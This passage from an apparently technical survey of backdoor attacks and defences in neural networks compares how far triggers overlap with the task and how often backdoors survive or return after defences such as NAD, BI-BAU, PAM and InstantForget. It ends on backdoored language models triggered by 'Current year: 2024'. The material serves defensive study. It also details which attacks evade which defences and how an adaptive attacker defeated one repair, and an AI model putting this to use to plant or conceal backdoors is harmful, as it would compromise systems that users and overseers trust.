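At 90°, the two tasks move the weights in unrelated directions. In practice, the researchers count about 70° as orthogonal, following earlier work on deep networks.

In the cat classifier, the gradient for a picture labelled "cat" is proportional to the list of the picture's feature values, followed by a 1 for the constant. An ordinary cat has the list (1, 1, 0, 1). A dog whose trigger sets c has the list (0, 0, 1, 1), which is at an angle of 66° to the cat's list. If the trigger sets b instead, the dog's list is (0, 1, 0, 1) and the angle is only 35°.

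The linearity score measures how close the backdoor is to a linear function. Zhang and colleagues take the 3% of neurons that contribute most on triggered images, add random noise to the inputs of this sub-network, and fit a linear relation between the changes in its inputs and outputs. The score is R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the fit explains, so 1 means perfectly linear. They expect a linear backdoor to be easier to find because a flat boundary can separate triggered inputs from clean ones.

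The table gives both scores for eight of the attacks on CIFAR-10, and the attack success rate after each of four defences. Neural attention distillation (NAD) trains the backdoored network to copy the internal attention patterns of a cleaner teacher network. The trigger is faint noise generated by a second network in Lira, a photo filter in the Instagram attack, and a combination of ordinary features in the composite attack.

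| Attack | Angle | Linearity | Fine-Pruning | NAD | Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Selective Amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 78.8° | 0.99 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 1.5% |
| Lira | 72.8° | 1.00 | 60.4% | 100% | 21.7% | 2.0% |
| Blended | 72.6° | 1.00 | 5.9% | 2.2% | 14.1% | 2.0% |
| SIG | 72.2° | 0.77 | 79.1% | 96.5% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| WaNet | 65.4° | 0.82 | 1.9% | 1.3% | 1.7% | 2.0% |
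| Instagram | 62.4° | 0.82 | 0.6% | 2.1% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Refool | 61.0° | 0.88 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 27.0% |
| Composite | 43.0° | 0.68 | 91.3% | 93.9% | 94.9% | 52.4% |

The two attacks with the smallest angles, Refool and the composite attack, resisted almost every defense. Neural Cleanse missed both. Four methods that search the training data for poisoned images found none of Refool's, and three of the four found none of the composite attack's.

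The scores predict much less about the other attacks. NAD failed against four of the 13 attacks that have scores. Two were Refool and the composite attack, but the other two, Lira and SIG, had the fourth and sixth largest angles. The Instagram filter's angle was only 1.4° larger than Refool's, yet all four defences removed the filter backdoor. The results differed on German traffic signs, where each of the four defences cut Lira's success rate to 1% or less, but the Instagram filter still worked more than 70% of the time after Fine-Pruning and NAD.

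The angle depends on the network as well as the attack. When Zhang and colleagues changed the activation function (the rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output) in the same type of network, the angle for BadNets fell from 78.8° to 47.1°.

A small angle could protect a backdoor for a simple reason. A training step of size η on clean images changes the loss on triggered images, with the attacker's labels, by roughly

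$$-\eta\; g_b\cdot g_c$$

If the angle between the clean-task and backdoor gradients is below 90°, clean training makes the backdoor slightly stronger. For gradients of equal length, the effect is nearly four times as large at 43° as at 79°. In the cat classifier, training on cats raises the weight of b, which also strengthens the effect of a trigger that sets b.

A large angle doesn't help clean training remove the backdoor, either. Using the linear approximation, Zhang and colleagues prove that clean training leaves the backdoor unchanged when the angle is exactly 90°. Orthogonality therefore helps only a defender who can find the backdoor's weights in some other way.

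#### Changing the angle while keeping the trigger

Attacks differ in many ways besides the angle, so Zhang and colleagues also modified attacks while keeping the trigger pattern the same. In one version, they trained the network to respond to the trigger only on pictures from a single class, so the trigger had to work together with that class's ordinary features. For a patch, this reduced the angle from about 79° to between 47° and 50°. After Fine-Pruning, the modified attack still succeeded 7%, 9% or 50% of the time, depending on the pair of classes, compared with 1% for the ordinary patch. The attack was therefore harder to remove when the angle was smaller, but how much harder varied widely among three versions with nearly the same angle.

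Another version trained the network to be less confident when it gave the attacker's answer. This lowered the patch's angle from 78.6° to 66.4° and raised the attack's success rate after NAD from 1.8% to 17.8%. In a network with a Blended trigger, training the neurons' activity to stay close to a clean network's lowered the angle even further, to 58.6°, but Fine-Pruning and NAD still reduced the attack's success rate to about 3% or less.

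Changing the poisoning rate from 1% to 50% hardly affected the angle for patches, Blended or WaNet, and Fine-Pruning and NAD both kept the attack success rate below 6% at every rate. This seems to conflict with Min and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning fails at low poisoning rates. Both defences do more than fine-tune, which may explain the difference.

### Eight attacks on one type of network

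In June 2026, Zhu and colleagues published a comparison that includes many of the methods described so far. They trained ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with each of eight attacks and gave every defence 5% of the training data as clean images. The table shows attack success rates for four of the attacks and averages over all eight. The BI-BAU row is for the untargeted version, which doesn't need to know the target class.

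| Defence | BadNets | Refool | SIG | Narcissus | Average attack success rate | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.70% | 99.30% | 99.44% | 99.78% | 99.64% | 89.91% |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.40% | 18.30% | 99.57% | 80.88% | 28.06% | 89.17% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.60% | 20.60% | 83.26% | 1.44% | 16.83% | 85.12% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.20% | 0.70% | 11.95% | 97.52% | 15.30% | 85.81% |
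| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 0.66% | 4.04% | 71.91% | 99.48% | 23.30% | 86.64% |
| CLP | 6.14% | 100.00% | 99.66% | 52.84% | 55.13% | 70.35% |
| I-BAU | 1.50% | 12.30% | 93.62% | 99.68% | 33.77% | 86.78% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 2.40% | 3.10% | 35.22% | 10.30% | 9.96% | 83.82% |
| BI-BAU | 1.10% | 4.10% | 0.51% | 2.24% | 1.41% | 85.60% |

Every defence did well against BadNets, and most did badly against at least one of the two clean-label attacks, SIG and Narcissus. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to entanglement, since both attacks tie the trigger to real pictures of the target class.

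A signature can fail badly, as CLP's did against Refool. Clean accuracy fell from 91.25% to 24.28%, and the backdoor still worked every time. The task evidently needed the channels that CLP deleted.

Which clean-label attack was harder to remove depended on the defence, so entanglement is probably not a single quantity. Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced SIG to 11.95% but left Narcissus at 97.52%, while BTI-DBF left SIG at 83.26% and reduced Narcissus to 1.44%. (The paper's text gives 80.88% for BTI-DBF against Narcissus, but in the table that figure belongs to Neural Cleanse.) Each attack seems to violate a different assumption, so calling both "entangled" hides a difference that matters when choosing a defence.

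The attacks also used different amounts of poison. Zhu and colleagues altered 10% of the training data for most attacks, 2.5% for SIG and 0.05% for Narcissus (25 images on CIFAR-10). The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of correct labels from the effect of having few poisoned examples.

#### What removing the backdoor has to cost

BI-BAU achieved a low average attack success rate but lost 4.31 points of clean accuracy. More than half of that loss came from SIG, where accuracy fell by 10.5 points, and Narcissus, where it fell by 8.9. The average drop for the other six attacks was about 2.6 points. SIG and Narcissus may use features that the network needs to classify clean inputs.

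Another experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests otherwise. They gave a defender the real trigger and fine-tuned the network on the usual clean data plus triggered pictures with their correct labels.

| Attack | Clean accuracy before | After fine-tuning with the real trigger | Remaining attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 90.00% | 87.95% | 0.10% |
| Blended | 90.98% | 88.42% | 0.00% |
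| WaNet | 89.54% | 87.57% | 0.30% |
| SIG | 88.81% | 85.89% | 0.00% |
| Narcissus | 91.18% | 86.28% | 0.48% |

Removing SIG this way lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 2.9 points, less than one point more than removing BadNets did. Removing Narcissus lowered it by 4.9 points. So with the right weights, this network can classify most clean pictures correctly without responding to the stripes. Most of BI-BAU's loss on SIG came from not knowing the trigger, and perhaps from its particular settings. In a second run, it lost 6.5 points instead of 10.5.

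On CIFAR-10, the overlap between trigger features and task features puts only a fairly modest limit on what a well-informed defender can keep, at least for common kinds of pictures.

### Testers disagree about which attacks are hard

In 2026, Yu tested Fine-Pruning and NAD against four attacks, also using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The table shows the resulting attack success rates alongside those Zhang and colleagues reported in 2024.

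| Attack | Fine-Pruning, 2024 | Fine-Pruning, 2026 | NAD, 2024 | NAD, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 1.5% | 20.7% | 0.9% | 10.4% |
| Blended | 5.9% | 41.1% | 2.2% | 17.1% |
| WaNet | 1.9% | 62.1% | 1.3% | 94.7% |
| SIG | 79.1% | 9.9% | 96.5% | 9.9% |

The 2026 results almost reverse the 2024 order. SIG was the only one of the four attacks that resisted NAD in 2024, but in 2026 it was among the easiest to remove, while WaNet survived. Results for Refool also differ widely between studies. After Adversarial Neuron Pruning, it still succeeded 94.3% of the time in Zhang and colleagues' tests, but 0.7% of the time in Zhu and colleagues' tests.

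The testers used different software settings, trigger strengths and poisoning rates, any of which could have affected their results. A defender can't tell from an attack's name alone how far its trigger overlaps with the task, because the overlap depends on the particular network and how the attacker trained it.

### Deleting the trigger's direction from the features

Yu tested separation more directly by giving the defender almost ideal information. For 5,000 training pictures, Yu recorded the features that reach the last layer both with and without the trigger, and subtracted one set from the other. A standard calculation (singular value decomposition) then finds the main direction $u$ of these differences. Deleting that direction from a picture's features $h$ gives

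$$h' = h-(h\cdot u)\,u$$

and the last layer classifies $h'$ instead of $h$. If the trigger had a direction of its own, this would remove the backdoor and leave the task alone.

Yu also tried deleting up to 256 of the 512 directions, and deleting them only partly. For every attack, deleting one direction completely gave the best balance between attack success and clean accuracy. The results are averages over three networks per attack.

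| Attack | Attack success rate after deletion | Alignment with the target class | Average gap | Triggered answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 13.9% | 0.960 | −0.667 | 85.8% |
| WaNet | 68.3% | 0.967 | +0.108 | 32.5% |
| Blended | 88.8% | 0.961 | +0.444 | 11.8% |
| SIG | 94.1% | 0.928 | +0.754 | 6.0% |

Alignment is the cosine between the trigger's direction and the last layer's weights for the target class, so 1 means they point the same way. The two are nearly parallel in all four cases, so the trigger shifts the last layer's input in much the same direction as genuine evidence for the target class does.

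Deleting that direction hurts the target class, as expected. Accuracy on clean pictures of the class fell from 96.9% to 76.5%, averaged over the four attacks. One class is a tenth of CIFAR-10, so this lowers overall accuracy by about two points, roughly the whole drop in clean accuracy that Yu measured.

But alignment can't explain why deletion worked on BadNets and failed on SIG, because BadNets is just as closely aligned as the others. The explanation must lie in the "average gap" column.

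#### When deletion changes the answer

Suppose the network gives a triggered picture a target-class score $z_t$, and the best score among the other classes is $z_o$. The margin is

$$m=z_t-z_o$$

Let deletion lower the target's score by $\delta_t$ and raise the best rival score by $\delta_o$. The best rival may be a different class after the deletion. A rival now wins if

$$z_o+\delta_o \;>\; z_t-\delta_t$$

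and rearranging this gives

$$m \;<\; \delta_t+\delta_o$$

The gap in the table is the margin minus the sum of the target's drop and the best rival's rise. The answer changes exactly when the gap is negative.

The drop in the target's score is

$$\delta_t=(h\cdot u)(u\cdot W_t)$$

where $W_t$ contains the target class's weights. Close alignment makes the second factor large, which helps deletion. It does nothing about the size of the original margin.

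In this small example, the alignment stays at 0.96 and only the margin changes. Suppose the last layer receives two features, *a* and *b*, and the trigger's direction is *a*. The score for "cat", the target, is 0.96*a* + 0.28*b*, and the score for "dog" is 2 − 0.1*a*. Two dog inputs with the trigger have the same *a* but different *b*.

| Features | Cat score | Dog score | Margin | Drop plus rise | Scores after deletion | Answer |
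|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 5) | 6.2 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 4.8 + 0.5 = 5.3 | cat 1.4, dog 2.0 | dog |
| (5, 10) | 7.6 | 1.5 | 6.1 | 4.8 + 0.5 = 5.3 | cat 2.8, dog 2.0 | cat |

Deletion removes 4.8 points of evidence for "cat" in both rows. In the second row, the other feature still supplies 2.8 points, which is enough to beat "dog". BadNets seems to behave like the first row and SIG like the second. SIG's trigger seems to reach the target class by more than one route, so deleting the main one isn't enough.

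Across the 12 networks, the average gap had a correlation of −0.98 with the share of answers that changed. The condition is exact algebra, so a strong correlation is expected and doesn't identify a cause. A defender who has triggered pictures can use the condition to determine whether deletion will work, but it doesn't explain why SIG leaves so much evidence for the target class behind.

The network also represents triggered pictures differently from genuine target-class pictures. Yu measured how far each picture's features lay from the usual range of clean ones. This distance separated triggered pictures from clean ones perfectly for SIG and nearly as well for WaNet, the hardest case. Triggered and target-class features overlap along the direction that determines the network's answer, but the features still contain enough information to tell the pictures apart.

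#### Erasing everything a linear test could detect

A more careful deletion might do better, so Yu also tried LEACE, which erases a concept from a network's features by making the smallest change that stops any linear classifier from detecting it. Here the concept is whether the picture contains the trigger. Yu again used paired clean and triggered features.

LEACE kept 99.6% accuracy on the target class but barely weakened the backdoor, lowering the average attack success rate from 99.5% to 99.2%. A third method edits the last layer's weights to remove whatever in the average triggered picture the clean classes can't account for. It left the attack success rate at 99.5%.

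Yu's explanation is that the erased direction encodes the target class as much as the trigger, so erasing either removes too little to change the model's answer or too much for the model to still recognize the class. That may be right, but LEACE also failed against BadNets, leaving the attack success rate at 97.7%, whereas simple deletion had reduced it to 14%. Part of the failure must therefore come from LEACE's objective.

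LEACE makes the average features of clean and triggered pictures equal. With a linear last layer, their average scores become equal too, but equal averages don't determine how the network classifies any single picture. Suppose there are ten equally common classes, and each clean picture scores 10 for its own class, 3 for "cat" if it isn't a cat, and 0 for everything else. The average score for "cat" is (10 + 9 × 3)/10 = 3.7, and for every other class it is 1. Now suppose every triggered picture scores 3.7 for "cat" and 1 for each other class. The averages match and the network classifies every clean picture correctly, but it also classifies every triggered picture as "cat", so the backdoor still works.

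A backdoor can therefore remain at full strength even when a linear test can't find the trigger. The LEACE result is good evidence against using this kind of erasure for unlearning, but weaker evidence that the trigger and task can't be separated.

### Why TBAR finds separation where the audit finds overlap

TBAR, which subtracts a trigger vector from the weights, reduced the success rates of the Blended and WaNet attacks to below 0.2% on all three of Abdelraheem and colleagues' main datasets. Deleting the trigger's direction from the features left the same two attacks at 88.8% and 68.3%. Both defenders had real triggered images, so access to them can't explain the difference. There are three obvious possible explanations, and no experiment has yet compared them directly.

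#### Weights and activations

Abdelraheem and colleagues edited the weights throughout CLIP's image network, while Yu edited the activations at one point, just before the output. A backdoor can be separate from the task in the weights and still overlap completely with it in the activations at that point.

The cat classifier can illustrate this if we split it into two steps. Let it first compute a single quantity, the evidence for "cat":

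$$h=2a+4b+4c$$

The classifier then answers "cat" if $h$ is above 3. A dog whose trigger sets c has $h=4$, and so does a cat with only b. The trigger and the task share the only direction at this last step, so deleting it leaves the classifier unable to recognise any cat. But setting the weight of c to zero in the first step removes the backdoor, and the classifier still recognises every cat. This is the easy case, in which the trigger has its own feature, but someone who audited only the last step would conclude that the backdoor can't be removed without losing the task.

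Some overlap near the output is unavoidable, because a trigger only works if it raises the target class's score above those of the other classes. In their classification tests, Abdelraheem and colleagues kept CLIP's text network fixed, so each class's direction came from its name and training couldn't change it. A successful trigger therefore had to move the picture's features towards the target class's direction. If this is right, Yu's audit should also show close alignment in their models, though this prediction is untested.

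Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning with the real trigger gives this explanation some indirect support. It changed the weights of the same kind of network that Yu audited, and removed the Blended, WaNet and SIG backdoors while lowering accuracy by two to three points. But fine-tuning can move the weights along any path, so this result doesn't show that subtracting a single vector would work on ResNet-18.

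#### CLIP and ResNet-18

CLIP learned from 400 million captioned pictures before it was backdoored, while Yu's networks learned only from CIFAR-10. Pre-training may give a network many distinct features, so that a trigger can have its own. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues' experiments suggest this, since their task vectors did not combine properly when training started from random weights. A larger network could also reduce the overlap. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with BadNets, the angle between the two tasks rose from 59.7° to 68.5° to 76.2° as the network grew from four to six to eight convolutional layers.

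Other evidence counts against a general advantage for CLIP. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image network on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and applied BI-BAU. For SIG, clean accuracy fell from 94.8% to 75.3% with the untargeted version and 72.3% with the targeted one, about twice the loss on ResNet-18. BI-BAU may simply suit this network less well, since the untargeted version also lost 22 points on Blended, which TBAR removed from CLIP with little loss of clean accuracy. These losses therefore aren't a direct measure of overlap, but they make it hard to assume that pre-training keeps trigger and task features separate.

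#### Correct and incorrect labels

The attacks in TBAR's tests all used wrong labels, which make a network more likely to learn a separate feature for the trigger. This can't explain the disagreement with Yu, though, because deletion also failed on Blended and WaNet, which also use wrong labels.

Yu's version of SIG probably used wrong labels too. Yu poisoned 10% of the training data, which on CIFAR-10 is as many images as one whole class contains. If all of those images had come from the target class, the network would have trained on no examples of that class without stripes and would probably have failed on clean ones, but it classified about 97% of them correctly.

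#### An experiment that would decide

The clearest test would apply both edits to the same networks. Researchers could backdoor three networks on one dataset: CLIP's image network, a ResNet-18 pre-trained on a large collection of photographs, and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. They would train each with the same triggers and number of poisoned pictures, once with wrong labels and once with correct ones. They would use one set of triggered pictures to compute a trigger vector to subtract from the weights and to find the trigger's direction in the last layer's features. They would then compare attack success rates at equal accuracy on clean pictures, measuring the target class separately.

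If the place of the edit matters most, subtraction should beat deletion on all three networks. If pre-training matters most, subtraction should work on the two pre-trained networks and fail on the one that wasn't, and comparing the two pre-trained networks would show how much CLIP's design adds. If labels matter most, both edits should do worse on the correctly labelled version of the same trigger on every network.

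## How to tell whether the right things were forgotten and kept

In most tests of the methods described so far, researchers report attack success rate and clean accuracy. They treat a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy as evidence that the defender kept the right features. But both numbers can look good even when the defender has damaged the network's performance on part of the task or left much of the backdoor in place.

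### What average accuracy hides

Clean accuracy is an average over classes. If $R_c$ is the change in accuracy on class $c$ and $w_c$ is that class's share of the test pictures, the change in clean accuracy is

$$\Delta A=\sum_c w_c R_c$$

*Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song et al., 2026) points out two ways an average over classes can hide damage. With $C$ equally common classes, a loss of δ points in one class lowers the average by only δ/$C$. Gains in other classes can also cancel the loss.

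The target class is particularly at risk because most repairs weaken the evidence for it. If the network stopped predicting that class, the attack success rate would be zero and clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 would fall by up to 10 points, which a tester would notice. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, clean accuracy would fall by only about 0.1 points, so both standard measures would look excellent.

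Researchers have mostly tested defences where this kind of damage is easiest to see. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 defence papers and found that over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, either alone or alongside other datasets. Both datasets have ten classes. They also found that researchers reported too little about how defences affect normal behaviour.

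Song and colleagues give an example with more classes, a CIFAR-100 network with a backdoor whose trigger differs for each image. They repaired it with D3, which pushes the weights away from their backdoored values. The attack success rate fell to 0.05% and clean accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost between 24 and 26 points in each of three repetitions. With only 100 test pictures per class, the worst of 100 classes will always look somewhat bad by chance, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a loss that large three times.

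The affected classes were not always the target class, and they changed from one repair to another. A tester who checks only the target class can therefore miss damage elsewhere. Song and colleagues propose computing the loss for every class,

$$D_c=\max\big(0,\;A_c^{\text{before}}-A_c^{\text{after}}\big)$$

and reporting the largest loss along with a summary of the worst-affected classes. Gains count as zero, so they can't cancel losses.

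This is harder for a defender than for a researcher with a full test set. A defender with five per cent of the CIFAR-100 training data has 25 pictures per class, so a single picture changes a class's accuracy by four points. Accuracy by class also changes little when the network fails on rare inputs within a class. If one cat in 500 has only feature b, misclassifying all of these cats lowers accuracy on cats by 0.2 points.

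### Resetting only the unusual pictures

InstantForget, Yu's own repair, edits features while the network runs and doesn't change the weights. It relies on the finding that triggered pictures often have unusual features, even when the trigger's main direction points towards the target class.

The defender records the last-layer features $h$ of 2,000 clean pictures and computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. Each new picture then gets the score

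$$s(h)=(h-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)$$

which is large when its features lie far from the usual range. The defender sets a threshold that about 10% of clean pictures exceed. When a picture exceeds it, the method replaces the picture's features with the average features of clean pictures from outside the target class.

Yu compared this with several variations. The table shows averages over four attacks and three networks per attack on CIFAR-10.

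| Version | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on the target class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.5% | 95.4% | 96.9% |
| Reset every picture to the non-target average | 0.0% | 9.8% | 0.0% |
| Reset flagged pictures to the target-class average | 99.8% | 89.0% | 98.4% |
| Reset flagged pictures to the average of all classes | 83.1% | 89.0% | 95.8% |
| Reset flagged pictures to the non-target average | 7.1% | 89.2% | 84.7% |

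Resetting every picture removes the backdoor by destroying the classifier. All pictures then have the same features and get the same answer, which is right for about a tenth of them. Resetting flagged pictures to the target-class average gives the highest accuracy on the target class but leaves the backdoor working at full strength. So neither backdoor removal nor target-class accuracy is enough on its own to show that the right things were forgotten and kept.

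The full method lowered accuracy by 12.2 points on the target class and by an average of about 5.5 points on the other nine classes. But it removed far more of the backdoor than deleting the trigger's direction, which left three of the four attacks mostly intact.

However, the attack success rate of 7.1% doesn't count triggered pictures that the network puts in other wrong classes. The reset gives every flagged picture the same features, so the network gives them all the same class, whatever they show. It no longer puts a triggered picture of a dog in the attacker's class, but it labels the picture "dog" only if that happens to be the fixed class. As with trigger shifting, a tester would need to measure accuracy on triggered pictures to see this.

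#### Where the reset failed

The WaNet attack still succeeded 27.7% of the time. The method failed to flag 27.8% of WaNet's triggered pictures, so nearly all of the remaining success seems to come from pictures the method never changed.

Yu also tried eight network designs with the same settings. Six gave good results, but on VGG16-BN and EfficientNet-B0 the method flagged only 10.1% and 27.2% of triggered pictures. The method also flags about 10% of clean pictures, so on VGG16-BN it did no better than choosing pictures at random.

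The damage also depended on which class the attacker targeted. After the repair, accuracy on the target class was 93.7% when the target was class 1 (cars in CIFAR-10), but only 72.6% when it was class 3 (cats). The reset may not account for the whole shortfall, since networks tend to classify cats less accurately anyway.

An attacker who prepares for the method can defeat it. Yu trained networks to keep the features of triggered pictures close to the clean average while still giving the target class. The method flagged 96.9% of triggered pictures, but the attack still succeeded 99.6% of the time. The networks had evidently learned to give the target class for the average features, so resetting a picture's features to that average produced the attacker's answer. Accuracy on the target class was 97.2%, probably because resetting clean pictures of that class also produced the right answer.

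The method is less practical than it sounds. The defender has to know the target class to leave it out of the average, and Yu used triggered pictures to choose the threshold and the strength of the reset. The method needs only clean data after that, but a defender without triggered pictures couldn't choose those settings the same way.

### Backdoors that come back

A low attack success rate also doesn't show how much of the backdoor remains. In the cat classifier, suppose $w$ is the weight of c, which starts at 4. A dog whose trigger sets c scores $w-3$, so the backdoor works whenever $w$ is above 3. A repair that lowers $w$ to 2.9 and one that lowers it to 0 both give an attack success rate of zero and perfect clean accuracy. But raising $w$ by slightly more than 0.1 would restore the backdoor after the first repair, while it would take an increase of more than 3 after the second.

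In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested for this difference in real networks. They briefly trained each purified model on clean pictures and a few poisoned ones, then measured the attack success rate again. As a control, they gave the same training to a network that had never had a backdoor. They had to use very few poisoned pictures, because with more, the control would learn the trigger too, and they could no longer distinguish relearning the trigger from learning it for the first time.

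The table gives averages over four attacks on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training data poisoned.

| Network | Attack success rate | After brief retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Feature Shift Tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | 2.2% | 4.6% |

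Before retraining, all seven networks looked nearly the same, and Feature Shift Tuning, an earlier method from the same group, matched the network that had never had a backdoor. The retraining results are good evidence that the purified models had kept something from the attack, because the same few pictures had almost no effect on the control, a fresh network. Fine-tuning with the real trigger removed what the other methods left, so a defender can remove it at least when they know the trigger.

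#### Moving further from the backdoored weights

To find out why the real trigger worked better, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each purified model with those of the backdoored network it came from:

$$\theta(t)=(1-t)\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}+t\,\theta_{\text{purified}}$$

The mixture is the purified model at $t=1$ and the backdoored one at $t=0$. For most methods, the attack success rate had risen above 20% by about halfway back to the backdoored model. For networks repaired with the real trigger, it was still 2% or less at that point, and rose only once the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mixture. The cat classifier behaves similarly. Averaging weights of 4 and 2.9 gives 3.45, and the backdoor works, but averaging 4 and 0 gives 2, and it fails.

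Their remedy, Path-Aware Minimization (PAM), tries to move the network further away. It uses triggers that BTI-DBF has reconstructed, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(f\left(x;\;\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_b-\theta}{\|\theta_b-\theta\|}\right),\,y\right)\right]$$

where $\theta_b$ stands for the backdoored weights, θ for the current ones and ρ for the size of a step back towards the backdoor. At each update, the defender takes this step, works out how training would correct the network there, and applies the correction to the current weights. In the cat classifier, a repair that has reached 2.9 no longer misclassifies triggered dogs, so there is little left to correct. After a step back to 3.2 the mistake returns, and correcting it pushes the weight further down.

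PAM lowered clean accuracy by about two points in the experiment above, and larger steps lowered it further. Min and colleagues used different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10. A defender who doesn't know the attack would have to choose ρ by watching clean accuracy, as Min and colleagues recommend.

#### The 2026 retest

In the paper that introduced BI-BAU, Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement on ten attacks, including several that mix trigger and task features. They also used a measurement from Min and colleagues that leaves the weights unchanged and tests whether small changes to triggered pictures can bring back the attacker's answer. The table shows averages for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate averaged 97.0% before any repair.

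| Defence | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | After brief retraining | With changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTI-DBF | 85.91% | 25.49% | 68.33% | 56.19% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 86.34% | 17.07% | 51.35% | 44.99% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 84.59% | 27.22% | 52.98% | 44.84% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 84.42% | 10.83% | 77.73% | 45.74% |
| PAM | 83.14% | 12.86% | 45.18% | 30.72% |
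| BI-BAU (untargeted) | 84.18% | 3.91% | 12.48% | 5.75% |
| Fine-tuning with the real trigger | 87.35% | 0.44% | 10.04% | 1.47% |

Shared Adversarial Unlearning had one of the lower attack success rates before retraining and the highest afterwards. A defender who chose a method by the usual measure could therefore pick one that leaves the backdoor easy to restore.

PAM did much worse here than in its designers' tests. This is partly because PAM depends on BTI-DBF to reconstruct the trigger, and the attacks here were harder. That can't be the only reason, because BadNets recovered to 58.1% here, compared with only 3.9% in the original test. The two teams used different settings, including the number of clean pictures in the retraining set, so their results aren't directly comparable.

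PAM also provides the clearest case of attacks with nearly identical scores after unlearning but different outcomes after retraining. On German traffic signs, it reduced the success rate of all nine attacks to 0.01% or less. After brief retraining, BadNets, Blended and WaNet stayed at that level, but Refool returned to 91.29%.

In one case, even fine-tuning with the real trigger didn't fully remove the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, it reduced Refool's success rate to 2.6%, but brief retraining raised this to 70.8%. The fine-tuning may not have changed the network much, since it lowered clean accuracy by only 0.25 points, compared with two to five points for most of the other attacks. On Tiny-ImageNet, the same procedure left Refool at 0.1% after retraining, so the recovery isn't a general property of reflection triggers.

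BI-BAU's advantage was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet too. Its average attack success rate rose from 4.4% to 31.9% after retraining, and SIG returned to 96.7%.

Zhu and colleagues' experiment with the parts of BI-BAU suggests that protecting the task can make the backdoor easier to relearn. After retraining, the average attack success rate over the four attacks was 65.7% for ordinary adversarial unlearning, 74.6% with only the protective parts added, 6.8% with only the erasing parts and 5.5% with both. The full method made the backdoors from these attacks much harder to relearn while keeping nearly the same clean accuracy as the ordinary version.

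### Comparing the network's internal activity

Relearning tests measure how quickly a backdoor returns, but not where in the network it remained. *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack* (Zhu, Liang and Wu, 2024) proposed the Backdoor Existence Coefficient, a three-step comparison of activations inside the network.

1. In the backdoored network A, find the neurons in each layer whose activity changes most when someone adds the trigger.
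2. Show triggered pictures to A, the purified model D and a clean network C, and measure how similar these neurons' activity is across the networks. The similarity measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which pictures produce similar activity in each network.
3. Rescale the similarity so that the backdoored network scores 1 and the clean one scores 0, then average over the $N$ layers:

$$\rho=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}$$

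Suppose that, in some layer, the purified model's similarity to the backdoored network is 0.8 and the clean network's is 0.5. The backdoored network's similarity to itself is 1, so the layer scores (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. This is closer to the backdoored network's score of 1 than to the clean network's score of 0. In the 2024 tests, the coefficient stayed high for several defences that had brought the attack success rate close to zero.

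For the 2026 comparison, Zhu and colleagues used only the last ten convolutional layers and used a curve to map the result to between 0 and 1. With their settings, a clean network scores about 0.12 and an unrepaired one about 0.88. The table shows the average coefficient and the average attack success rate after retraining, both taken over the seven attacks for which they reported the coefficient.

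| Defence | Average coefficient | Attack success rate after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 0.48 | 44.1% |
| BTI-DBF | 0.14 | 71.2% |
| Shared Adversarial Unlearning | 0.12 | 80.4% |
| BI-BAU (untargeted) | 0.11 | 9.6% |

Zhu and colleagues take BI-BAU's low coefficient as evidence that it removed the backdoor from the network's deeper layers. But Shared Adversarial Unlearning has almost the same coefficient, and networks treated with it relearn the backdoor more than eight times out of ten. Adversarial Neuron Pruning has by far the highest coefficient, yet networks treated with it relearn the backdoor less than those treated with either BTI-DBF or Shared Adversarial Unlearning.

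The two measures may disagree because activity can change a lot while the weights stay close to values that would restore the backdoor. In the cat classifier, a weight of 2.9 already gives the right answer for triggered dogs. A low coefficient therefore shows that the network now processes triggered pictures differently, but is weak evidence that the backdoor would be hard to restore.

### When the attacker's answer is missing but the right one is too

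A tester can easily count how often an image classifier gives the attacker's answer, because the classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a language model can word the same answer in many ways. One study repeated two published removal methods on Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, both with about seven billion parameters. The trigger "Current year: 2024" made the models respond with one fixed refusal sentence. The usual measure counted an attack as successful only if that exact sentence appeared.

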